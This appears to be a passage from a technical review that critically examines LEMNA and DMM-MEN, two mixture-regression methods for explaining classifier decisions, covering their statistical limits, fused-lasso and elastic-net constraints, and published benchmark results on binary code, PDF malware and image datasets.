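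Larger problems can also leave more than one possible fit. Guo and colleagues count $K(2+d)$ parameters for $d$ features, or 822 for six components and the 135 PDF features. They fit these parameters to 500 perturbed samples, an average of about 83 per component. Features absent from the file stay at zero in every sample, so a file with few features has fewer coefficients to estimate. But for a file with many features, the samples alone may not determine the coefficients of a typical component.

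### The average of the mixture is linear

What output does the fitted mixture predict for an input that nobody has sent to the classifier? The expected value follows directly from the formula:

$$E[y \mid x] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \beta_k x = \Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \beta_k\Bigr) x.$$

The sum in brackets does not depend on $x$, so the expected output is a linear function of the features, however many components there are. The intercepts also average to a constant. If the decision boundary is where the expected probability equals 1/2, the mixture's boundary is a hyperplane, like LIME's. DMM-MEN's expected log-odds are linear for the same reason.

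In the example, the expected output is $\bigl(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1)\bigr)x = 0$ for every $x$. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1/3. An ordinary regression with an intercept predicts the constant 1/2, and its error is 1/12. The mean of any mixture of this kind is a linear function, and ordinary regression finds the linear function with the lowest mean squared error on the samples, so the mixture's mean cannot have a lower error on the same samples.

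The mixture's parameters record which lines occur and how often, but not where each line applies. Predicting with something other than the mixture's mean does not remove this limitation. For $|x|$, the fitted distribution at each $x$ has one peak at $x$ and one at $-x$, and always choosing the larger of these two values would reproduce the function. But $-|x|$ leads to exactly the same mixture, with the same slopes, weights and variances. Any rule that uses only these parameters and $x$ therefore gives the same prediction for both functions, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

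Hoshikawa (2013), in *Mixture regression for observational data, with application to functional regression models*, re-examined a claim that mixture regression predicts better than linear regression and found no advantage when the group of a new observation is unknown. The best available prediction is then an average of the lines with fixed weights, which is itself linear. Wade, Inácio and Petrone (2023), in *Bayesian dependent mixture models*, derive the same limit for Bayesian mixtures with infinitely many linear components, the family to which DMM-MEN belongs. Such a model can flexibly fit the shape of the scatter around the mean, but not the mean itself. Zhang, Inácio and Wade (2026), in *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering*, warn that wrongly assuming fixed weights can substantially degrade predictions.

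The gain over a single line therefore comes only from choosing a component after seeing $y$. This is legitimate for an explanation, because the analyst already has the classifier's output for the file, but it becomes a problem when the analyst uses the explanation to predict the effect of changing the file. At $x = 1$, the chosen component has slope +1 and implies that moving to $x = -1$ would lower the output from 1 to −1, when the real output would still be 1. The coefficients hold only if the changed input belongs to the same component, and the analyst has to query the classifier again to find out whether it does.

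Using $y$ to choose the linear model also makes a close match at the explained input weaker evidence that the model's coefficients are right. The nearest of six predictions tends to be closer to $y$ than a single prediction would be, even if none of the six models has the right coefficients.

### Weights that depend on the input

A mixture of experts removes the limit by letting the weights vary with $x$. In Jordan and Jacobs (1994), *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, both the components and the weights are generalized linear models, meaning linear functions of the input passed through a fixed transformation. A common choice for the weights is

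$$\pi_k(x) = \frac{\exp(a_k + c_k x)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j + c_j x)},$$

where the numbers $a_k$ and $c_k$ determine where component $k$ dominates. Guo and colleagues cite Jordan and Jacobs when they introduce LEMNA's mixture regression, but they keep the weights constant.

For the absolute value, let the component with slope +1 have the weight $1/(1+e^{-cx})$ and the other component the rest. The expected output is then

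$$x \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-cx}} - x \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{cx}} = x\tanh(cx/2).$$

This approaches $|x|$ as $c$ grows. At $c = 10$ the two differ by less than 0.06 everywhere. Swapping the weights gives an approximation of $-|x|$, so the model now represents the two functions differently.

Hoshikawa obtains varying weights differently, by also modelling the distribution of the inputs in each group. The position of a new input is then evidence about its group. Wade and colleagues also discuss keeping the weights constant and making the components nonlinear, for instance with splines (curves made of joined polynomial pieces). That would defeat the purpose here, because explanation methods use linear components for their readable coefficients.

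### Which approximation theorem holds

Guo and colleagues claim that, given enough samples, mixture regression "can nearly perfectly approximate the decision boundary", whether the boundary is linear or not. This is false for the mixture's mean when the weights are constant and the components are linear, because the mean is then linear too. No other prediction rule based on the fitted parameters solves this in general, since $|x|$ and $-|x|$ can produce the same fitted parameters.

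Guo, Huang and colleagues cite a chapter by Marin and colleagues, who say that a mixture with enough components approximates most probability distributions well, such as the distribution of conscripts' heights. Marin and colleagues also briefly describe mixtures of regressions, but they don't claim that these can approximate a decision boundary. Guo, Huang and colleagues cite the chapter correctly for probability densities, but then conclude that their mixture can approximate any learning model with high accuracy.

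That conclusion does not follow. Since a classifier is deterministic, a mixture that matches it must put all its probability on the classifier's output $f(x)$ for every $x$. If the weights are constant and positive, every component must therefore predict $f(x)$ at every $x$. The components are linear, so $f$ must be linear too.

Nguyen, Lloyd-Jones and McLachlan (2016), in *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models*, proved that for every continuous function $f$ on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite mixture of linear experts with weights of the exponential form above has a mean within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every input. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but a fit to 500 samples may not find them. It also doesn't give a rate at which the error shrinks as components are added. *An Introduction to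 the Practical and Theoretical Aspects of Mixture-of-Experts Modeling* (2017) reviews a second theorem that gives such a rate for a narrower class of functions.

However, switching LEMNA to varying weights would not necessarily improve its explanations. Nguyen and colleagues set all the experts' slopes to zero in their proof, so each expert predicts a constant and the weights produce all the variation. Relevance scores taken from the experts' coefficients in such a model would be zero for every feature, even if the approximation were excellent. The scores would have to reflect how the weights change with each feature, so a single component's coefficients would no longer be a complete explanation.

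## LEMNA: mixture regression with tied neighbouring features

LEMNA, short for Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation, fits a new mixture regression for every decision it explains. It also applies a constraint called the fused lasso, which makes neighbouring features take similar coefficients. Guo and colleagues added this constraint for recurrent networks, which read each byte in the context of the bytes around it.

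### From one input to a ranked list

To explain why the target classifier assigned the input $x$ to its class, LEMNA takes these steps.

1. Set a random subset of the features of $x$ to zero. Do this $N$ times with different subsets.
2. Send the $N$ perturbed samples to the classifier and record the probability $y_i$ of the class in question.
3. Guess starting values for the weights $\pi_k$, coefficients $\beta_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$ of the $K$ mixture components.
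4. Use Bayes' rule to compute $\hat z_{ik}$, the probability that sample $i$ belongs to component $k$.
5. Update the weights, coefficients and variances to suit these probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the components stop changing.
7. Choose the component that best approximates the classifier near $x$, and rank the features by its coefficients.

Steps 4 and 5 are the E-step and M-step of expectation maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is unknown, in this case which component each sample belongs to. Suppose two components have equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.2, and they predict 0.9 and 0.3 for a sample whose actual output is 0.8. The E-step then gives the sample a probability of 0.95 of belonging to the first component and 0.05 of belonging to the second.

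The M-step adds up these probabilities, $n_k = \sum_i \hat z_{ik}$, and sets

$$\pi_k = \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat z_{ik}\,(y_i - \beta_k x_i)^2.$$

For the coefficients it solves a regression on the samples of component $k$:

$$\min_{\beta_k} \sum_{i \in k} (y_i - \beta_k x_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=2}^{d} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S.$$

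The constraint is the fused lasso. Without it, this would be ordinary EM for a mixture regression.

The published description leaves some choices to the implementer. Guo and colleagues run the coefficient regression on the samples "assigned" to a component, which would put the sample above entirely in the first component. Standard EM would instead count it as 0.95 of a sample there and 0.05 in the other. They also give no formula for the "best" component in step 7. The obvious candidate is the component with the highest $\hat z$ for $x$ itself.

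LEMNA's regression weights all perturbed samples equally, regardless of how many features were removed. LIME gives less weight to samples farther from $x$, though the effect is weak at its default settings. LEMNA is therefore local only in that it generates its samples by perturbing $x$ and picks a mixture component that fits $x$.

LEMNA fits a separate mixture for every input. Guo and colleagues report that each explanation takes about 10 seconds, and that explaining 25,040 byte sequences took about 2.5 hours on a server running 30 threads.

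### What tying neighbours does to a byte sequence

Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues introduced the fused lasso in 2005. The usual version, as in the R routine *fused least squares*, penalises both the size of the coefficients and the differences between neighbouring ones. LEMNA limits only the differences, so it does not shrink the coefficients of irrelevant features towards zero.

In the sequence 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, for example, a function starts at 83, and the last three bytes form one instruction, which reserves stack memory. Suppose an unconstrained regression gives the seven bytes the coefficients 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose also that the model represents each byte as kept or removed and that the removals are independent, so the fitting error grows with the squared distance from these values. The constrained solutions are then as follows.

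| Limit $S$ | Each 90 | 83 | ec | 4c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 or more | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.575 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12853 | 0.12863 | 0.12863 | 0.12863 |

At $S = 0.125$ the explanation highlights the whole instruction instead of the single byte ec, as Guo and colleagues intended. They compare this to explaining a negative product review by the phrase "not worth the price" rather than the word "not" alone. However, ec no longer stands out, although the unconstrained fit gave it a coefficient three times that of the byte 83.

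The coefficients in this table are invented. In LEMNA's actual explanation for the same sequence, the top-ranked feature was the byte with value 90 before the function start. That byte is a do-nothing instruction that compilers often insert as padding before a function.

The fused lasso, which Guo and colleagues describe as a way to capture dependency between features, does so only in a limited sense. A component with tied coefficients has the form $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2(x_2 + x_3) + \cdots$, which is still a sum of separate effects. If a network needs both 83 and ec, removing either one destroys the evidence, but the tied model predicts that half of it remains. The fused lasso changes nothing for the earlier AND classifier, because the best linear fit already gives its two features equal coefficients. Only the mixture could help there, by putting some samples in another component.

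Neighbouring features should not always get the same score. One byte may be evidence for a function start and the next evidence against it, but the constraint still pulls their coefficients together. LEMNA also has no specific mechanism for dependencies between distant bytes.

### A limit of 0.0001 for code

For the function-start detectors, Guo and colleagues use $N = 500$, $K = 6$ and $S = 0.0001$. Since $S$ limits the sum of the differences along the sequence, it also limits the gap between any two coefficients, so all 200 coefficients of a component must lie within 0.0001 of each other.

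Whether the limit of 0.0001 is tight depends on the scale of the features. If LEMNA's regression uses the same decimal byte values as the detector, a difference of 0.0001 between two coefficients changes a byte's contribution by at most 0.0255, because the largest byte is 255. The classifier's output for the example ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. If removing 83 alone took the output from one extreme to the other and its neighbours had no effect, the coefficient of 83 would have to be about 0.0075 higher than theirs. The rise to 83 and the fall after it would then total 0.015, which is 150 times the limit.

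With coefficients this close together, a component without an intercept does little more than multiply the sum of the remaining byte values by a constant. The seven bytes of the example add up to 1,019. A component that correctly predicts 0.99 for the whole sequence would predict about 0.86 without 83 and 0.85 without one of the 90s. Removing a 90 lowers the prediction slightly more only because 90 is a larger number than 83. The network's first layer is an embedding, which looks up a list of learned numbers for each byte, so the network treats 83 and 90 as two different symbols rather than as a smaller and a larger number.

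However, the ranking can be meaningful even under a tight limit. In the last row of the table, the three bytes of the instruction still rank above the padding, though only by 0.0001. LEMNA ranks coefficients, so it can use a difference that hardly affects the model's predictions.

But the ranking becomes very coarse. The limit caps the total of all the rises and falls in score along the sequence. As the limit approaches zero, the best fit (barring ties) has a single step, at the point where a step reduces the error most, and the bytes on each side of it share one score. Highlighting one byte in the middle of a sequence would require both a rise and a fall. Guo and colleagues, however, print explanations that mark bytes in four grades of colour and sometimes single out one byte or a pair as the main reason. Either the constraint was looser in practice than the formula implies, or the order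 within tied groups came from small numerical differences in the solver.

Their code release, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, allows for the first possibility. Its documentation lists the R package genlasso as a requirement. As Arnold and Tibshirani (2022), in *genlasso*, describe it, the package computes a whole path of solutions to problems such as the fused lasso. Such a path runs over the weight $\lambda$ in

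$$\tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - \beta x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{d} |\beta_j - \beta_{j-1}|.$$

A large $\lambda$ corresponds to a small $S$, so a value of 0.0001 would make neighbouring coefficients almost equal if it is the limit $S$, but would barely tie them if it is the weight $\lambda$. The paper defines it as a limit and explains that raising it relaxes the constraint. However, the documentation does not state how the code uses the value or scales the bytes. It also lists a dimension-reduction step before the fit, which the paper does not describe for LEMNA. The argument about near-equal coefficients therefore applies to the published method, but perhaps not to the software behind the published results.

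A second implementation did behave as the formula predicts. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) used LEMNA with three components and a limit of 0.001 for sequences in *Don't Paint It Black*, an early version of their comparison of explanation methods. One of the classifiers was VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in 50-token snippets of C and C++ code. After they divided the scores for each snippet by the largest one, many tokens had a LEMNA score close to the maximum, which they attribute to the fused lasso. The same division would give every byte in the last row of the table above a score of at least 0.999.

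### A limit of 10,000 for PDF files

For the PDF classifier, Guo and colleagues keep $N$ and $K$ but raise $S$ to 10,000 because they consider these features relatively independent. The order of the 135 features is also largely a matter of convention, so there is little reason to tie neighbours. If all coefficients lie between −1 and 1, the 134 differences add up to at most 268, so the constraint has no effect and LEMNA is a plain mixture regression. Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, chose $S = 10$ for network traffic features and considered even that high enough to disable the fusing.

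Without the constraint, the coefficient of a feature that the file lacks is undetermined, because the feature is zero in all 500 samples. Warnecke and colleagues illustrate the problem with images of handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation attributed the classification of a 7 partly to the empty space under its top bar, which distinguishes it from a 9. LEMNA could not mark that space as relevant, because its perturbations only remove ink.

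This makes it puzzling that the LEMNA paper's explanation of a malicious PDF includes three metadata properties that the file lacked, since perturbing that file alone cannot show that they matter. A possible reason is in the released code, where the PDF example fits a related mixture model to the classifier's outputs for many real files, some with the properties and some without. If the printed explanations came from a similar fit, the scores for absent features would make sense, but they would describe the classifier's behaviour over many files. This would also be consistent with all four PDF explanations in the paper listing the same five features in different orders.

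In an explanation printed by Nadeem and colleagues, LEMNA gave a coefficient of 1.0 to the destination's type-of-service field in a network flow and less than a billionth of that to every other feature listed. The field was already 0 in that flow. If their samples came from setting features to zero, the field never changed, so the samples contained no information about the feature LEMNA ranked highest.

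With a tight limit on the differences between neighbouring coefficients, zero-valued features get scores from their neighbours. For example, perturbation can change only the first three bytes of the common padding instruction 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00, because the other four are already zero. The fused lasso extends the coefficients of the first three bytes to the four zeros, so the whole instruction is highlighted. This makes the explanation easier for an analyst to read, but the scores of the zeros are not evidence that the network uses them.

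### More parameters than samples

Guo and colleagues justify fitting a separate mixture for each class by the rule of thumb that more parameters require more samples. A joint mixture for $L$ classes would need $LKd$ coefficients and $L^2K$ variances and covariances, which for ten classes and 200 features would be 12,000 and 600. The same rule counts against LEMNA's own settings. By their method of counting parameters, its six components have 1,212 for a sequence of 200 bytes and 822 for the PDF features, but LEMNA fits them to only 500 samples in each case.

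For code, the parameter count exaggerates the problem. If the limit of 0.0001 reduces each component to two blocks of equal coefficients, five numbers describe it: the two values, the position of the step, the variance and the weight. Six components then have 30 parameters, and 500 samples are easily enough to estimate them. The tight limit protects LEMNA against fitting noise, but it also leaves components that can barely distinguish one byte from another.

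The PDF settings offer no such protection. A component that holds no more samples than the file has nonzero features can usually fit them all exactly. Its variance then falls to zero and its density at those samples grows without limit, so the likelihood that EM tries to maximise has no maximum. The result depends on the starting guess. Implementations of mixture models often set a minimum variance to prevent this, but the published formulas for LEMNA do not include one.

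Statisticians have fitted mixture regressions with more coefficients than observations, but with other safeguards. *L1-Penalization for Mixture Regression Models* (2012) predicts a bacterium's production of vitamin B2 from the activity of its genes. A lasso penalty removed most of the genes, and cross-validation, which tests each model on data left out of the fit, compared models with one to five components. The best model had three components, used 51 genes and improved on a single linear model by 17%. LEMNA has neither safeguard on PDF files, since no penalty removes features and it uses six components for every file, whether or not six suit the file's samples.

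The imbalance between parameters and samples grows with the size of the input. DAMD, another classifier in the comparison by Warnecke and colleagues, detects Android malware from an app's raw instructions, and its input can have 520,000 features. For such an app, LEMNA would have more than 1.5 million parameters even with three components, but the comparison gave it 500 samples.

### How sensitive the results are to the settings

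Guo and colleagues report trying many configurations of settings without a change in their conclusions, and they print results for four, all on the detector trained on programs compiled without optimisation. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures how far LEMNA's estimates are from the classifier's probabilities. The other columns give the positive classification rate, the share of altered inputs that receive the original label, in three tests based on the 25 top-ranked bytes of each sequence. The first test removes these bytes, the second copies them into an input of the other class, and the third replaces all other bytes with random values. A good explanation has a low rate in the first test and a high rate in the other two.

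| $N$ | $K$ | $S$ | RMSE | Bytes removed | Bytes copied | Other bytes random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0102 | 5.79% | 93.94% | 98.04% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0118 | 5.94% | 94.32% | 98.18% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 5.80% | 93.71% | 97.89% |
| 500 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.0114 | 5.83% | 93.21% | 97.73% |

The scores stay within half a percentage point even with 300 samples, when there are four parameters per sample by the paper's count. This is to be expected if the fused lasso leaves only a few dozen of the 1,212 parameters free, but would be surprising if all of them were.

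The table covers too narrow a range to show that the fused lasso or the mixture is responsible for the good scores. Both values of $S$ are very tight. A run with a loose limit would have shown what tying neighbours contributes, and a run with $K = 1$ would have shown what the mixture contributes. The comparison with LIME cannot replace these runs, because LIME lacks both the fused lasso and the mixture and also weights its samples. There is no corresponding table for PDF files, where the fit has the least protection.

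The scores are also evidence that near-equal coefficients do not make LEMNA's ranking arbitrary. Removing the 25 top-ranked bytes out of 200 changed the label in 94% of cases, and LEMNA did far better than a random choice of bytes. The ranking therefore retains some information about the right location. A high score may not require much of this information, though, since the evidence for a function start usually lies within a few bytes of it. A method that always returned the 25 bytes closest to the function start might also score well, and Guo and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

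### Do recurrent networks need a special method?

In 2018 Guo and colleagues wrote that no existing explanation method worked well on recurrent networks. They considered white-box methods too specific to convolutional networks, and thought black-box methods such as LIME were unsuited to features that depend on each other.

The objection to white-box methods holds for some of them but not for gradients. A recurrent network is a chain of differentiable steps, so the chain rule gives the gradient of its output with respect to every element of the sequence. For bytes, the gradient is taken with respect to the numbers in each byte's embedding, and a user can combine the results into one score per byte. Integrated gradients needs only these gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs an extra rule for networks such as LSTMs, a common recurrent design, because its proportional rule covers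 only sums and some LSTM units multiply two signals. Such a rule already existed, and Warnecke and colleagues used an implementation of it by Arras and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues knew of one attempt to use gradients, by Chua, Shen and colleagues (2017), who applied them to a recurrent network in *Neural Nets Can Learn Function Type Signatures From Binaries*. Guo and colleagues dismiss the result in a footnote, saying that the method had to ignore dependencies between features and therefore had low fidelity. An experiment could have settled this, but they do not compare LEMNA with any white-box method. Their baselines are LIME and random selection, and they remark that SHAP was slow and did worse than LIME.

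Warnecke and colleagues published the first version of their comparison in June 2019, eight months after LEMNA appeared. For VulDeePecker, they removed up to 40 of the top-ranked tokens and tracked the classifier's score for the original class. The average score over these removals (lower is better) was 0.57 for both LIME and integrated gradients, 0.63 for relevance propagation, 0.76 for LEMNA, 0.86 for the plain gradient and 0.87 for SHAP.

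These results contradict the general claim about recurrent networks, since two white-box methods worked on one and did better than LEMNA. LIME also did better, despite assuming independent features. The plain gradient did worse than LEMNA, so the doubts about simple gradient methods had some basis. The comparison does not overturn the original results on function starts, because it used a different network, a re-implementation of LEMNA, three components instead of six and a limit ten times looser. But going from six to four components and loosening the limit made little difference in the sensitivity table, so the network and the task are more likely explanations for the gap. A function start depends mostly on a few adjacent bytes, which suits a method that ties neighbours, while the evidence for a vulnerability may be scattered over a snippet, for example between where a program sets a buffer's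 size and where it copies data into the buffer.

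## DMM-MEN: a Bayesian mixture for single decisions and whole classes

DMM-MEN stands for "Dirichlet process mixture model with multiple elastic nets". Guo and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in December 2018, two months after LEMNA, but the model is older than LEMNA. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had already tried it on handwritten digits and newsgroup posts in *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models*. Like LEMNA, it is a mixture regression, but the number of components in use depends on the data, and it uses elastic nets instead of the fused lasso. Its designers wanted it to explain whole classes as well as single decisions. When a user fits the mixture to many images of one class, it should show which pixels the classifier is generally sensitive to.

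### Weights from a broken stick

A DMM-MEN user sets only an upper limit $J$ on the number of components, and a Dirichlet process governs how many of them carry real weight. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over mixtures with infinitely many components. The usual way to construct one starts with a stick of length 1. Break off a share $u_1$, which becomes the weight of the first component, then break a share $u_2$ off the remainder for the second, and so on:

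$$\pi_1 = u_1, \qquad \pi_k = u_k \prod_{h<k}(1-u_h).$$

DMM-MEN stops at component $J$, which receives the remaining weight. With $J = 4$ and shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15.

Each share comes from a Beta$(1,\alpha)$ distribution, whose mean is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so a small $\alpha$ gives most of the stick to the first few components. *Nonparametric Bayes Models for High-Dimensional and Sparse Data* (Yang, 2010) gives the expected number of components that $n$ samples occupy under the prior as $\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha/(\alpha+i-1)$. For 500 samples, this is about 7 if $\alpha = 1$ and about 40 if $\alpha = 10$. DMM-MEN also puts a prior on $\alpha$, so the data can shift it.

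Yang warns against treating the process as a "magic clustering approach", because the priors still determine how heavily an extra component is penalized. The cap $J$ matters less, since with $\alpha = 1$ and $J = 20$ the last component's expected share is $2^{-19}$, or about two millionths. Still, a referee asked in the published reviews of the paper by Guo and colleagues why the model needed a cap at all. Samplers without a cap existed, and Yang describes one.

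### What an elastic net keeps together

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed to fit a linear model by minimising

$$\sum_i (y_i - \beta x_i)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_l |\beta_l| + \lambda_2 \sum_l \beta_l^2.$$

The first penalty is the lasso's, and the second is that of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero.

Suppose that two kinds of JavaScript marker always occur together in a collection of PDFs, and that a linear model needs a combined coefficient of 0.6 for them. The lasso penalty is the same whether one marker gets 0.6 and the other nothing, or each gets 0.3. The lasso therefore has no unique solution, and its software may well return just one of the markers. The sum of squares is 0.36 for the first split and 0.18 for the second, so the elastic net chooses the even one. Zou and Hastie also proved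 a bound for features that are merely similar. If the features are standardised, the outputs centred, and two coefficients have the same sign, these coefficients differ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}\sum_i |y_i|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features.

An even split ensures that the analyst sees both markers, but it may be wrong as an explanation, since the network may use only one of them. If the two always occur together in the data, the analyst can't tell from that data which one the network uses.

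The bound uses the correlation between features across the samples in the fit. LIME and LEMNA switch features off independently, which separates even markers that occur together in every real file. The correlation between those markers is then about zero, and the bound no longer keeps their coefficients close. The grouping can therefore do much more in a fit to real files or images than in a fit to perturbed copies of one input.

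### Several elastic nets in one mixture

DMM-MEN has several pairs of penalties $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and each component $k$ uses one of them. A single pair would push every component equally towards sparsity, but one group of images may depend on a few pixels and another on a broad area. The model infers the penalties and which pair each component uses, along with its other parameters. A component can end up close to a lasso, close to ridge regression, or in between.

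For the pair that component $k$ uses, the prior on the coefficient of feature $l$ is

$$\beta_{kl} \mid \tau_{kl} \sim N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\lambda_2}(1-\tau_{kl})\right), \qquad \tau_{kl} \sim \text{Inv-Gamma}_{(0,1)}\!\left(\frac12,\ \frac{\lambda_1^2}{8\sigma_k^2\lambda_2}\right).$$

The second distribution is an inverse gamma restricted to values between 0 and 1. Each coefficient has its own $\tau_{kl}$. If it is close to 1, the variance is close to zero and so is the coefficient. If it is close to 0, the coefficient has the full variance $\sigma_k^2/\lambda_2$ that ridge regression would allow. A large $\lambda_1$ pushes most of the $\tau_{kl}$ towards 1, and as $\lambda_1$ approaches zero only ridge regression remains. Averaging over $\tau_{kl}$ gives a density proportional to

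$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda_1|\beta_{kl}| + \lambda_2\beta_{kl}^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right),$$

which is the elastic net penalty in the form of a probability.

Guo and colleagues first write this prior as a sum over all possible combinations of the coefficients' signs. A second referee thought this inconsistent with the form they give later, but the two agree in the published paper, since both reduce to the density above once the component's penalties are known.

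DMM-MEN has a similar name to Yang's earlier model, the multiple Bayesian elastic net. Yang's model is a single regression that can shrink different coefficients towards different values, some of them nonzero. DMM-MEN shrinks every coefficient towards zero, with a strength that varies between mixture components.

On PDF files, these priors give DMM-MEN some protection that LEMNA lacks. The variance of a component with few samples cannot shrink to zero, because the prior on $\sigma_k^2$ makes tiny values very improbable. If a feature is zero in every sample, its coefficient has a mean of zero instead of being undetermined.

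### Fitting by simulation

LEMNA's fitting procedure returns one set of parameters, whereas DMM-MEN uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many sets in sequence, with plausible values appearing more often than implausible ones. It mostly uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. One step randomly assigns each sample to a component, with probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Another redraws the shares of the stick. If $\alpha = 1$ and 400 of 500 samples are in the first component, the first share is drawn from Beta$(401, 101)$, which has a mean of about 0.80. Further steps redraw the coefficients, the variances and each component's choice of penalties.

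Some of these distributions have no standard form to draw from. For those, the sampler uses a Metropolis–Hastings step, which proposes a new value and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the old and new values agree with the data and the prior. The penalties probably need this step, because they also appear in the constant that makes the prior add up to 1.

The numbering of the components is arbitrary and can change between draws, so the draws must be relabelled before averaging. In the earlier absolute-value example, component 1 might have slope +1 in half of the draws and −1 in the other half, so its average slope would be zero, as would component 2's. Guo and colleagues use an algorithm by Cron and West that renumbers the components in each draw so that each component keeps as many of the same samples as possible.

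Zou and Hastie's elastic net selects features by setting some coefficients to exactly zero, but Yang points out that estimates from samplers like DMM-MEN's are never exactly zero. A DMM-MEN user therefore still has to choose where to cut off the ranking, for example after 150 pixels. This also weakens the claim in *Scrutinizing the Weakness and Strength of AI System* (Guo, Xing and Su, 2018), a talk on the method, that the elastic net selects only the most important features.

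The second referee doubted that the Markov chain would explore the posterior well with 784 pixels, and noted that several settings of the priors were missing. The main paper reports running times but no convergence checks, so it does not resolve the doubt about the chain.

### Explaining a class

For a global explanation, the user records the classifier's log-odds for many real samples of one class and fits one mixture to all of them, without perturbing any. Samples in the same component share their coefficients, which reduces the class to a few patterns. The code release, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, demonstrates this on the trousers in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The trouser images fall into several components, but the accompanying tests use only the largest, so they do not check the patterns for the rest.

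Guo and colleagues tested such patterns on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both of which contain images of 28 by 28 pixels. They drew a random 30% of the images fifty times and altered between 50 and 150 top-ranked pixels. They set these pixels to zero in images of the class and to the class average in other images. Changing 50 to 75 pixels, less than a tenth of the image, greatly altered the classifications, whereas changing as many random pixels had no significant effect. They also created images with suitable values in the top 50 pixels and random values elsewhere. The classifiers assigned about half of these to the intended class, but hardly any of the images in which 150 randomly chosen pixels were filled in instead.

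Random pixels are a weak baseline on these images because many of them lie in the black background. The pixels that are brightest on average in the class would be a stronger baseline, and that comparison matters because the published formula has no intercept. If a classifier returned log-odds of 6 for every image of a 7, its outputs would contain no information about which pixels matter, and a regression with an intercept would give every pixel a coefficient of zero. Without an intercept, the regression can fit the 6 only through the pixel coefficients, and the pixels lit in nearly every 7 fit it best. The heat map would then resemble an average 7 whatever the network had learned, and erasing the highlighted pixels would still change the decision because it would erase the digit. Real outputs do vary, and the software may handle the intercept differently, but the tests cannot distinguish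 a map of the classifier's sensitivities from a map of the typical digit.

Better evidence comes from predictions about new inputs. In 2017 Guo and colleagues noticed that all their digit patterns lay in the centre of the image, and that the pattern for the digit 1 allowed only limited rotation. They guessed that the network would fail on digits that were off-centre or rotated too far, and made such digits by hand to test this. The network misclassified every example shown in the paper, with close to 99% confidence. An explanation of a single decision would not readily have suggested these failures, though someone who knew that MNIST's digits are all centred might have guessed them too.

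The newsgroup experiment allowed a more direct check because the classifiers were a random forest and a support vector machine, whose own weights show which words they rely on. The posts were about IBM-compatible PCs or Macs. For each topic, the mixture's top four words matched those of the original models, apart from small differences in order for the support vector machine. The random forest's four words for Macs were "mac", "apple", "quadra" and "edu". Since "edu" has no obvious connection with Apple hardware and probably came from university e-mail addresses, the global explanation exposed a dataset artefact. However, the comparison covered only four words per topic, and neither model was a neural network.

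### Explaining one input

For a local explanation, Guo, Xing and Su describe fitting the mixture to a set of data samples and then finding the component that contains the case in question. For large photographs, their method is more like LIME. They generate random variations of a single image, reduce the number of features by using image segments instead of pixels, and fit a new mixture to the results.

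Their 2018 comparison with LIME and SHAP used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. They selected 10,000 samples, blanked out all but the top 20 segments of each image (10 for ImageNet), and ran the classifier on the results. The table gives the share of images that it still classified correctly, with the average probability of the correct class in brackets.

| Images | DMM-MEN | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
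| MNIST | 100% (99.89%) | 99.95% (99.84%) | 94.10% (94.01%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% (97.59%) | 98.32% (93.49%) | 90.10% (86.03%) |
| ImageNet | 85.6% (69.36%) | 66.05% (47.46%) | 14.20% (7.85%) |

On MNIST, DMM-MEN's lead over LIME is one image in 2,000. The background of an MNIST image is already black, so blanking it changes nothing, and any method that picks out the strokes of the digit returns almost the original image. ImageNet is the more demanding test, and DMM-MEN leads by nearly 20 percentage points on it.

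Guo and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP did worse because they assume a linear decision boundary. But the two fit much the same kind of linear model, and their ImageNet results differ by 52 points, so something else must matter a great deal, perhaps the weights or the number of samples. The main paper does not include a run with a single component or without the elastic nets, which would have shown where DMM-MEN's advantage comes from.

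The confidence intervals printed for ImageNet also seem too wide. DMM-MEN's average probability of 69.36% has an interval from 47.88% to 90.18%, which overlaps with LIME's. A 95% interval for an average over 10,000 images would extend at most one percentage point either way. The printed intervals must therefore describe something else, such as the variation between images, or come from far fewer images.

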